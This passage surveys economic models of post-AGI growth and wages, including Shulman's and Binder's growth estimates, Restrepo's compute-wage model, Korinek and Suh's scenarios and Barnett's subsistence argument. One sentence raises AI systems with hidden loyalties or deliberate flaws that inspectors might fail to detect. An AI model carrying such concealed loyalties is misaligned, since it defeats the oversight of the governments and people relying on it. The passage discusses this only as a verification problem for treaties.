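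Living things copy themselves much faster. Cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, while fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that larger and more complicated organisms take longer, and that the human population grows by at most about 4% a year. Shulman answered that wild animals spend much of their time looking for food, whereas farmed chickens, which have all they can eat, grow to an enormous size in six weeks. Humans also need years of education, while a trained AI model can be copied in full. These organisms prove that physics allows fast self-copying, but they are weaker evidence about an economy that needs mines, chip factories and thousands of specialized parts.

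### Doubling every year with existing methods

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, instead used industrial data to estimate how fast an economy could grow with robots and chips in place of workers. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), took the data from the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others, and from companion tables that list the machines and buildings each industry owns. Using the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand, Binder estimated that physical output could double about once a year.

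The calculation assumes no new inventions. It depends very little on energy parity, because chips and robots are such a small part of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would not slow growth much. The payback time for a single robot also leaves room for higher costs. A $30,000 machine that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

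The yearly doubling is the maximum growth rate for an economy that reinvests all its output and has already replaced its workers. If it reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months. Giving up fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Growth would be slower still at first, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build more. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. The method also holds 2017 techniques fixed, so it leaves out both better designs and the rising cost of poorer ores.

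Binder's estimate is several times slower than Shulman's but much better supported by evidence. Shulman's budget requires roughly a thousandfold increase in energy use, or ten doublings. These would take a decade at Binder's top speed of one doubling a year, compared with 150 years at the present rate of one every 15 years. In both versions, the explosion depends on cheap AI that can do what people do and on robots it can control. Energy parity mainly determines how large the economy's mental workforce can eventually become on a given supply of power.

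### The condition for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu had put the argument into a standard growth model in 2023. Output Y depends on the number of workers L and on other capital K, such as buildings and machines:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Erdil and Besiroglu hold productivity, A, constant and let L include AI workers. The economy saves a share s of its output. It spends part of that on AI workers, at c dollars each, and the rest on other capital. Growth is fastest when 70% of the investment goes to AI workers. With A fitted to the American economy of 2019, the growth rate is then:

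growth per year ≈ 1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7

They call growth "explosive" if world output rises by at least 30% a year. The formula gives growth that fast when c, the cost of an AI worker, is at most $150,000 × s^(10/7).

| Cost of one AI worker | Growth if the economy saves 20% | Saving needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 151% | 4% |
| $8,600 | 45% | 13% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 20% |
| $30,000 | 19% | 32% |
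| $150,000 | 6% | 100% |

Their own estimate, $15,000, just meets the condition at a saving rate that Western countries have often reached. But it uses the H100's speed with sparsity, and the dense speed doubles the cost to $30,000. Newer hardware more than offsets this, since a Rubin GPU at an assumed $60,000, running at the same 40% of its peak speed, lowers the cost to about $8,600. The estimate of the brain's computing power matters more than either correction. If a worker needs 10^16 FLOP/s, the cost on their figures is $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produces. They expected hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would offset that tenfold increase in a little over eight years.

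The table leaves out wear and tear. If chips last four years, a quarter of them need replacing each year, which takes 17.5 percentage points off the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that an economy saving 40%, as some in East Asia have done, could still grow by 30% a year even if all its capital wore out at 30% a year. By their formula, an average delay of just over three years between saving money and having the finished machines would reduce 30% growth to about 19%.

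The cost also excludes robot bodies. Adding a $100,000 industrial robot would raise c to $115,000. But a robot working around the clock does the work of about four full-time employees, so the cost per employee replaced would be around $26,000.

In their other model, research raises productivity, and growth keeps getting faster if r + d is greater than 1. Here r measures how much productivity responds to extra research, and d measures how much output responds when the economy increases everything it can build. They take a value of 0.32 for r from American data. Human workers can't be manufactured, so with a human workforce only capital accumulates, d is about 0.3, and the sum is about 0.62. With AI workers, doubling everything roughly doubles output, so d is about 1 and the sum is about 1.32. Scarce land or energy would lower d, but explosive growth remains possible as long as d stays above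 0.68.

### Flat growth and better computers

Computing has become billions of times cheaper, yet economic growth in rich countries has been flat or falling for half a century. If computing power can replace labour, one might expect growth to have sped up somewhat already.

Shulman replies that computers have so far done only a small part of the economy's work, so shortages of other inputs soon limited the benefit of more computing. He estimates that each doubling of computing power has increased the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. He expects this to rise to a full doubling or more as machines learn to do more jobs. Until recently, computers also had very little computing power compared with the world's human brains. Even if each H100 chip is as good as a person, adding 10 million of them to a world of 8 billion people increases the total computing power of brains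 and chips by about an eighth of one percent.

This explains why past growth could stay flat, but it also means past growth can't confirm the theory, so those who want historical support look further back. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* describes a world economy that doubled every 900 years or so until the Industrial Revolution and every 15 years after it. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* uses this jump and earlier ones, including the growth of animal brains, to project another within about a century, after which the economy would double every month. There have been very few such jumps, and the evidence for the early ones comes from quite different kinds of data, so estimates of when another would happen and how fast growth would then be are close to guesswork. The history does show that a few centuries of steady growth don't guarantee that growth will stay steady.

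### Tasks that resist automation

Economists' most common objection is that the work machines can't do could limit growth from AI, through what is called the Baumol effect. Farming, for example, once employed most people, but it became so productive that food got cheap, and it is now a small part of rich economies. Spending moved to services such as education and health care, where productivity has grown slowly.

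Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how tight that limit would be. Suppose that AI does every task except a fraction f, and does so much of them that they are no longer scarce. The workers it replaces all move to the remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of:

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Here ρ is a negative number that describes how poorly one task substitutes for another, and more negative values mean tighter bottlenecks. If people still do 10% of tasks and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold. With the pessimistic values of 25% and −2, it rises eightfold, which is still 30% growth a year if it happens within eight years. If no task can substitute for any other, the formula reduces to 1/f. Binder's example assumes this extreme case, so if people keep one task in 20, output can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers.

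Both calculations assume that displaced workers can do whatever work is left. A driver replaced by a machine does not become a surgeon, so a shortage of particular skills would become a constraint sooner than the formula implies. The formula also gives the size of the increase but not how long it takes. A ten-thousandfold rise over 80 years is only 12% a year, though Erdil and Besiroglu consider a delay that long implausible. They add that automating the last few tasks has the greatest effect, because those tasks are the bottleneck.

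Physical work is the most likely to take a long time to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if computing power can grow without limit, people keep a role in production only if some essential physical task is impossible to automate at any cost. If computing power is limited, a very high cost of automating the task is enough. Shulman thinks economists who raise physical work as an objection often deny the premise without noticing, by assuming machines that can do all mental work but can't control a robot. Binder points out that human operators have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, so what robots lack is control. His point is persuasive about what robots can do, but less persuasive about how cheaply and reliably they can do it.

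### Human service and regulation

Some people may want a human to do a job however good the machine is, and Shulman uses nannies as an example. A robot nanny could be available day and night, with the skill of the best human teacher and experience drawn from millions of children. A parent who insisted on a person would have to pay someone who was also rich and had better things to do. Shulman compares this to billionaires, who don't spend their fortunes hiring other billionaires as waiters. If incomes were roughly equal, the parent would have to work about an hour for each hour of care.

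The argument is weaker if incomes are unequal, because a rich minority could then employ everyone else. People also pay to watch humans play chess, decades after computers became better at it. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5 to 10% of present tasks have value only when people do them, and calculate that output could still rise 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Even if a preference for human waiters held down measured GDP, it would not stop anyone from building power stations or weapons.

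Governments could block AI, just as many rich countries have made nuclear power too expensive to build and restrict the construction of homes. Shulman answers that a country gave up little by refusing nuclear power, since it was only somewhat cheaper than the alternatives and France could not supply the whole world with it. If a country refused AI, a permissive one, such as the United Arab Emirates, might become a hundred times richer. He thinks nuclear weapons are the closer comparison, because the great powers all built them or joined an alliance with a country that had.

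Erdil and Besiroglu cite England, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. A modern chip industry would be harder to smuggle. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few governments could hold back a permissive country for some time. In Forethought's interview *how fast is post agi growth*, Binder says that physical output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation, and that competition makes restraint unstable. Shulman is less sure about the top speed. He hopes the great powers would agree to slow down, perhaps to a doubling every year instead of every month, because elections and treaties can't keep up with anything faster.

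Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and consider each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They give regulation, scarce resources, slow automation, unreliable AI and faulty statistics a 10 to 33% chance each of preventing it, and the other four 1 to 10% each. If the objections were independent, with a 20% chance for each of the first five and 5% for each of the rest, the chance that at least one prevents explosive growth would be 73%. They argue that the objections are not independent, since very capable AI would help to overcome several at once. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives.

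### Forecasts that disagree

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares recent forecasts of AI's effect on yearly economic growth, which differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have a baseline scenario in which full automation takes 20 years. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI will add about 0.12 percentage points a year.

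According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Acemoglu estimates that productivity will gain no more than 0.66% over ten years, and less than 0.53% after accounting for tasks that are hard to learn because they depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Binder objects that a well-known estimate of this kind in effect assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities for a decade. That criticism of the number is fair, given what agents could do in theoretical physics by 2026. Acemoglu's distinction between tasks has held up better, since the same generation of agents did much worse on Epoch AI's untidy office work.

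*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that human checking will be the last bottleneck. Even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% would limit growth. The paper cites the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who find that growth becomes explosive only if automation removes every such "weak link". By the 1/f rule, though, an economy in which people did only the last 1% could grow a hundredfold before reaching that limit, if enough people could check the machines' work.

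Other papers model whether AI can keep speeding up AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that models must not only get smarter but also need less computing power to run, so that the same chips can support more automated researchers. Otherwise, the research workforce stays the same size while new ideas get harder to find, and progress slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that human labour, data, or computing power for experiments could each hold the process back. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) likewise describes the conditions for explosive growth from automated research as demanding. These results weaken the case for the faster versions of Shulman's scenario, which rely on rapid invention, but matter less for Binder's yearly doubling, which assumes no research.

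### Who would own the output

If people could no longer earn a living by working, they would depend on property or on their governments. Shulman is not worried about poverty in democracies. Some governments already spend half of national income, and if output rose a hundredfold, the same share would make everyone rich. Taxes would also do less harm. Taxing wages or investment discourages people from working or investing, but auctioning the right to use land or sunlight does not reduce the supply of either. Shulman thinks that voters who could either earn $500,000 a year from work or receive $100 million as a share of natural resources would easily choose the share.

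Dictatorships worry Shulman more. Rulers have needed their people as soldiers, police and taxpayers, which has limited how badly they could treat them. Robots would remove that need. Binder compares the result to countries that live off oil, whose rulers can ignore the population and often do. Shulman notes that Norway and Alaska share their oil money widely while elites elsewhere steal it, so the outcome depends heavily on existing institutions. A government could also program its robot police to obey one person, or a parliament, and make the arrangement very hard to change. He thinks the right to emigrate would then be one of the few remaining protections.

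Differences between countries would grow just as quickly. With Binder's yearly doubling, a two-year lead would give a country four times its rival's production. With Shulman's monthly doubling, a one-year lead would give it 4,096 times as much. An economy that far ahead could build thousands of interceptors for each of its rival's missiles, and swarms of small drones to find and disable its rival's nuclear weapons, so nuclear deterrence might fail. A fourfold lead is also dangerous, but countries already live with differences that large, so this argument depends heavily on the speed of growth. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, considers whether authoritarian states could win the industrial race even if they lost the race to AGI.

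A lead could become permanent if the first country claimed resources that nobody owns, because other countries could later copy its technology but would find those resources taken. Most sunlight falls on the oceans, largely outside any country's territory, and Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much energy as Earth. According to him, the Outer Space Treaty makes space the common heritage of all mankind, but a country with self-copying machines might occupy the Moon and the asteroids before others could respond.

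Shulman wants governments to make agreements about this before any of them knows who will be ahead. Countries that supply something essential, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines, could ask for treaty guarantees in return. Governments would also need to check that the leader's AI systems had no hidden loyalties, which he admits may be very hard, because nobody can find every deliberate flaw in a large program such as Windows. Inspectors might have to monitor the code and training data from the start, or each country might have to train its own copy from a shared recipe.

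### Heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. Shulman expects this to limit growth on the planet even if energy stays plentiful. Nuclear reactors could in principle supply his whole budget of 10^16 watts, but the resulting heat would average about 20 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, roughly five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

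Solar panels warm the climate less because they use sunlight that is already arriving. A panel on dark ocean adds little heat, since the water would have absorbed most of that light anyway, while one on bright desert sand adds more. Shulman suggests that countries could divide up the right to emit heat, for example by population, as they might with carbon emissions.

Energy efficiency matters far more once heat is the limit than while chips are the main expense. A given heat allowance supports 31 times as many AI workers at 20 watts each as at the Rubin site's 625 watts. The alternative is to move the computers off the planet. A data centre in orbit could transmit drug designs to Earth while its heat stayed in space.

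## Restrepo's model of wages when computing can replace labour

In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, models what people would earn in an economy of machine workers. He assumes that AGI arrives and that the world's compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing. In his model, a machine that can do someone's job does not push their wage to zero, because compute used for one job is not available for another.

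### Work done by people or by compute

For each type of work, the model adds what people do to what computers do:

X = L + Q ÷ α

X is the amount of work done, L the number of people doing it, Q the compute assigned to it, and α the compute needed to replace one person. If α for translation were 10^13 FLOP/s, a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s would do the work of 100 translators. For work that nobody knows how to automate, α is infinite. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes α finite for every type of work. Even with AGI, α may be so large for many jobs that they cost far too much to automate.

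Restrepo includes robots by letting Q stand for energy as well as compute. For jobs that seem to need a human touch, he assumes that α is high but finite. An AI therapist that never got tired and knew its patient perfectly might make up for not being human, though it would take a lot of compute.

Total output depends on the amounts of all types of work, and doubles if they all double. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow forever unless the amount of that work also grows or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed, at a moderate price, while the economy grows. He suggests that this category includes crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps the work of academic economists.

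Compute eventually does all bottleneck work. If one such job were left to people while ever more compute did everything else, that job would hold back the rest of the economy, and its price would rise until automating it was worth the cost. Supplementary work may never become that expensive, so some of it may never be automated.

### From multiplying to adding

A small invented economy shows what this does to wages. It has 100 people, who can calculate or repair, and its output is the square root of calculations times repairs. One unit of compute replaces 100 people at calculating but only one at repairing. If computers can't repair, they do the calculating (given at least one unit of compute) and all the people do repairs. Output is then:

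√(100 × Q × 100) = 100 × √Q

People and compute multiply each other here, so extra compute makes each repairer more valuable.

Now suppose that computers learn to repair. The 100 people save the 100 units of compute that their repairs would otherwise take, so the economy has the equivalent of Q + 100 units. If Q is at least 100, it does best to use half of the total on each job, which gives:

output = 5 × (Q + 100)

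Each unit of compute and each person now adds 5 to output. No employer will pay a repairer more than 5 when a unit of compute does the same work for 5.

Restrepo proves a general version for any economy in which doubling all work doubles output. Once compute does all the bottleneck work, output equals a constant A times the sum of the world's compute and the compute that would replace its workers, plus a limited contribution from people in supplementary jobs. A person's wage is at most A × α, where α is the value for the most compute-intensive work they can do. People in supplementary jobs that nobody automates earn less than this, because higher wages would make it profitable to automate their jobs.

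In money terms, A is the rent of compute. If 10^15 FLOP/s rents for $2 an hour, a person whose work takes that much compute can earn at most $2 an hour. For work that takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the cap is $200 an hour.

The table shows wages in the invented economy, and the labour share (the part of income paid as wages), as compute grows.

| Units of compute | Wage if computers can do both jobs | Labour share | Wage if only people can repair | Labour share |
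|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 100 | 5 | 50% | 5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.01% | 500 | 50% |

When computers can do both jobs, the wage stops rising once it reaches 5, but output keeps growing in step with compute, so labour's share of output falls towards zero.

The constant wage depends on holding technology fixed. In another version of Restrepo's model, compute does scientific research, which raises the productivity of everything else. If compute grows at a rate g, output grows at g × (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. His equations imply that wages also grow, at g/β, though the labour share still goes to zero. With compute growing 20% a year and β equal to 2, output would grow 30% a year and wages 10%.

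### Why total wages do not fall

Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than they did before computers. If a small, representative group moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way, they would produce output worth their old wages, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth their new wages. If the old wages were higher, the move would raise total output. But in the model, competitive markets already maximise total output, so the old wages can't have been higher. In the invented economy, people earn 0.5 without computers and 5 at the end.

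The comparison is with an economy that has no compute. In *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that today's economy is already partly automated, and that going from there to full automation might not benefit workers. The table supports their objection. With 10,000 units of compute, repairers' income falls by 90%, from 50 to 5, once repairs can be automated, though they still earn ten times as much as people did before computers.

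Restrepo's result also concerns total wages, so some workers can lose while others gain. And it assumes that people receive what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues doubt this would last if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power.

### When the limit starts to matter

If every person has the same α, the labour share cannot exceed:

people × α ÷ (Q + people × α)

Restrepo illustrates this limit with estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s for the human brain. For the world's computers he uses 10^21 FLOP/s, citing a count from early 2023, and he mentions an estimate that they could reach 10^54 FLOP/s in the long run. At 10^15 FLOP/s per person, 8 billion people have a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. With computers at 10^21 FLOP/s, the formula limits labour to 99.99% of income, which is almost no restriction. Compute would have to double about 13 times to equal the human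 total and limit labour to half of income. At 10^18 FLOP/s per person, it would have to double about 23 times.

Several of those doublings have already happened. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, the world's AI computing capacity was 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. This unit compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed without sparsity, which is about 2 × 10^15 operations a second for an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The total is therefore about 4 × 10^22 operations a second, forty times Restrepo's figure.

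The next table shows when the world's compute would equal the human total. The earlier date in each range assumes that compute triples every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025. The later date assumes that compute grows 2.5-fold a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives this slower rate for the capacity of newly sold chips.

| Compute per person (FLOP/s) | Doublings from Restrepo's 10^21 | Doublings from March 2026 | Date |
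|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 13 | 7.6 | 2031–2032 |
| 10^16 | 16 | 11 | 2033–2034 |
| 10^17 | 20 | 14 | 2035–2037 |
| 10^18 | 23 | 18 | 2037–2039 |

After that date the limit would fall quickly. Labour could receive at most 9% of income with ten times as much compute as the human total, and at most 1% with a hundred times as much.

Not everyone works, and a full-time employee works less than a quarter of the hours in a year. Counting only working hours would bring the dates forward by about three doublings, or roughly two years. But chips seldom run at their peak speed. If they averaged 40% of it, that would delay the dates by a little over one doubling.

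Restrepo's upper figure for the computing power of a single human brain is 10^18. The Fortune article *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mistakenly gives this as the total for all human brains combined. If it were, the world's AI chips would already have 40,000 times the computing power of humanity.

The dates also depend on growth continuing at its present speed, and Thompson and colleagues warn that it may slow. Ordinary processors improved by 52% a year in the decade before 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, and GPUs face the same physical limits. More spending has made up for slower technical progress. Epoch AI estimates that the compute installed in 2025 was 2.7 times the 2024 figure. If the price of compute fell by a factor of 1.5, as Roodman and Bye's figures suggest, then spending rose by a factor of 1.8, a rate companies can't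 sustain for long. If each doubling took three years, the table's date of 2031 would become 2049.

### What α measures

All these dates use estimates of the brain's compute, which come largely from counting synapses and spikes. But α is the compute that actual software needs to do a person's job. Ideal software would need no more than the brain estimate to do mental work, since that amount is enough by definition, and might need far less. Korinek and Suh note in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that a computer needs one FLOP to add two numbers, while a brain may use the equivalent of billions.

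Language is a less extreme case. A model with 32 billion parameters performs about 64 billion FLOP per token. To write 400 tokens a minute, at least as fast as people usually talk, it needs 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, less than a two-thousandth of 10^15. If all work took so little compute, the work of 8 billion people would take 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and the formula would already limit labour to 8% of income, compared with the 66% from which Korinek and Suh start their simulations. The figures differ so much because the formula applies only after computers can do all bottleneck work, and for much of that work α is still infinite.

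Existing software can also use more compute than a brain-based estimate, for example when an agent tries many approaches before one succeeds. Better algorithms can then lower α quickly. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved language models by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. That figure applies only to training, and nobody has measured α for whole occupations. A tenfold error in α moves the dates in the table by two to two and a half years.

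### Gradual and abrupt transitions

Restrepo describes two extreme paths to full automation. On one, programs for each job exist before there is enough compute to make them worth running. Workers leave a job gradually as compute takes it over, and total wages rise throughout. The wages of people with a particular skill may fall for a while, but they don't change suddenly. In the invented economy, the wage climbs from 0.5 to 5 and stays there.

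On the other path, compute is plentiful, but the programs needed to automate some jobs don't exist yet. Employers automate a job as soon as someone writes a program for it. Until then, people whose work is hard to automate earn a premium, because abundant compute makes their skills scarce. When a program can do the last task they were needed for, their wage drops to the cap. The drop is larger if the program takes longer to arrive. With a million units of compute, the repairers' wage would fall from 500 to 5.

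Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the abrupt path, and compares Restrepo's premium with the pay of construction workers on data centres, who earn about 32% more than those on other sites. But Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which suggests a shortage of compute. Both can be true of different jobs, the kind of mixture that Thompson and colleagues expect. Agents already do well-defined calculations in physics, so the supply of compute matters there, while no model has yet met the standard for employees on Epoch AI's office tasks.

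They also expect adoption to be slow, because AI costs far more than people for many tasks. They cite a 2024 study of computer vision, which found that in many cases employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Zhu's index of AI prices fell at about that rate. The price of the cheapest model at a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster, by a factor of 13 a year, so jobs that don't need the newest model could become worth automating well before the study suggests.

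### Korinek and Suh's wage paths

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. A rising threshold separates tasks that machines can do from harder ones that still need people. They reason that the tasks people do may have a maximum difficulty, because a brain has finite computing capacity. If so, the threshold passes that maximum in a finite time, and automation is complete.

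Wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Capital here means all machines, including computers, measured so that one unit does as much as one worker at a task both can do. Labour remains scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as:

capital ÷ labour > automated tasks ÷ remaining tasks

If machines can do 90% of tasks, the economy needs more than nine units of capital per worker to keep labour scarce, and if they can do 99%, it needs more than 99 units. If investment falls behind, people have to compete with machines at tasks both can do, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns.

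Wages can switch suddenly from rising to falling. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital per worker and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Once machines can do about 83%, wages fall by roughly 85%, even though people are still needed for some of the work. A long period of rising wages is therefore not evidence against a later collapse.

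Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising, while output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then grow again from about year 9 |

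In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat, much as in Restrepo's model. In the bout-of-automation scenario, however, some tasks always remain for people, so labour becomes scarce again once there is enough new capital to do the automated tasks.

The brain's finite capacity is a good reason to think that machines could in principle do all mental work, but it isn't enough to predict when they will. The hardware can arrive long before the software, as happened with Moravec's forecast, whereas Korinek and Suh's threshold rises at a steady exponential rate.

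A society could also decide not to automate everything. Korinek and Suh call jobs that people reserve for one another, such as those of priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing. They also model a government that slows automation to maximize wage growth. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government would step in after about 14 years, and wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost everything it could have produced.

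### Physical work that stays hard to automate

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* drops Restrepo's assumption that α becomes finite for every job. If some essential physical task has an infinite α, the amount of physical work depends on the number of people, however much compute there is. The paper combines mental and physical work in the same kind of formula as the invented economy, so labour keeps a fixed share of income. In the right-hand columns of the first table, repairers are the labour that compute can't replace, and they always receive half of income. If physical work had a weight of 20% in the formula, labour would receive 20%, and wages would still rise in proportion to output.

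The fixed share follows from that formula. If mental work were a poorer substitute for physical work, labour's share would rise towards 100% as compute grew, and output would stop growing. A very high but finite α only delays automation. If physical work took a thousand times as much compute as mental work, compute would have to double ten more times, which would take six to eight years at present rates. Robots would probably take longer than that to spread, because factories can't yet increase robot production as quickly as the world is adding compute.

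Some work may be hard to automate for other reasons. Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators value. But they also show that growth does not require AGI in Restrepo's strict sense, only that computers do a set of tasks that can keep output growing even if all the others stay fixed. Athletes could then keep their jobs without limiting growth.

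### Land, energy and wages below subsistence

Restrepo's guarantee about total wages holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Thompson and colleagues similarly object to his assumption that doubling all work doubles output, since people and computers can't create additional rare minerals.

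Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, develops this argument for Epoch AI. He uses a standard formula:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Output Y depends on technology A, labour L (including AI workers), capital K and land W, and the exponents on labour, capital and land add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow by a factor s while land and technology stay fixed, wages are multiplied by s^(−c), where c is the exponent on land. With a c of 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages and a millionfold expansion cuts them by three-quarters. Technology has to double to offset the thousandfold expansion, which seems easy enough when AI is also doing research.

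Barnett accepts that technological progress may keep wages from falling for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation runs out, more AI workers will mean lower wages. He adds that wages could fall sooner if companies can make AI workers much faster than railways, factories and other equipment for them to use, creating a shortage of equipment.

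In a world with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence, because people would starve and labour would become scarce again. AI workers remove that floor if they cost less to sustain than people do. Energy efficiency hardly affects the cost of AI work today, but it would then matter much more. Suppose that crops turn 1% of sunlight into food, a generous figure for crops, and solar panels turn 20% into electricity. The land that feeds one person at 100 watts could then supply 2,000 watts of electricity. At the Rubin site's 625 watts per 10^15 FLOP/s, that would run about three machines that each match the brain's computing capacity, which Carlsmith estimates at 10^15 FLOP/s. If matching a person takes 10^17 FLOP/s instead, one machine would need as much land as 31 people, and people would cost less to sustain.

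Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a job at which they are least inferior to machines. Barnett points out that this guarantees them work but not a wage they can live on. He guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. The model supports the direction of the long-run effect but contains no dates, so the probabilities are Barnett's own judgement.

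Korinek and Suh find that fixed resources can eventually lower wages even without AGI. When they add a resource such as minerals, with a 10% share of income, to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years and labour is no longer scarce after about 25. In a separate extension in which automation also speeds up research, wages rise along with output. They do not model both effects together, so it is unclear which would dominate.

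Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would be higher than before, and people own those resources as well as their labour. However, a higher total would be little help to someone who owns no land.

### Who owns the compute

Barnett stresses that low wages need not mean poverty, because people could live on dividends, government payments or charity. In Restrepo's model, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo suggests either redistributing it through a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

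Ownership of AI compute is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Location also matters because governments can most easily tax computers on their own territory. Stewart reports that about 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

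Pension funds and small investors own shares in the five companies, so many people share ownership of the companies' 71%. But Lichtenberg quotes Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, as saying that 40% of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets.

Korinek and Suh expect the exceptional profits from compute to be temporary. When machines suddenly become able to do many new tasks, the few existing chips earn very high returns. Investors then build more chips, until compute earns no more than other capital. This would limit the profit on each chip but would not restore labour's share of income, because the owners of chips and other machines would still receive most of it.

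### Employment in 2026

Recent studies show some effect on young workers but no general loss of employment. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment.

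This pattern fits Restrepo's early stages, in which people move out of automated tasks while the rest of their work still needs them. Employers can also stop hiring beginners more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff or cut their pay, so young workers may simply be the first affected. But some tasks are also automated every year in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, where wages never collapse. The same data are compatible with all four of their scenarios, which differ mainly in what happens when few tasks are left.

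The two findings are also about jobs, whereas in both models everyone who wants to work can do so, and wages adjust. A test of Restrepo's cap would need an occupation in which AI can do everything people do. Economists could then check whether wages there follow the rent of the compute that replaces a worker or keep rising with the rest of the economy.
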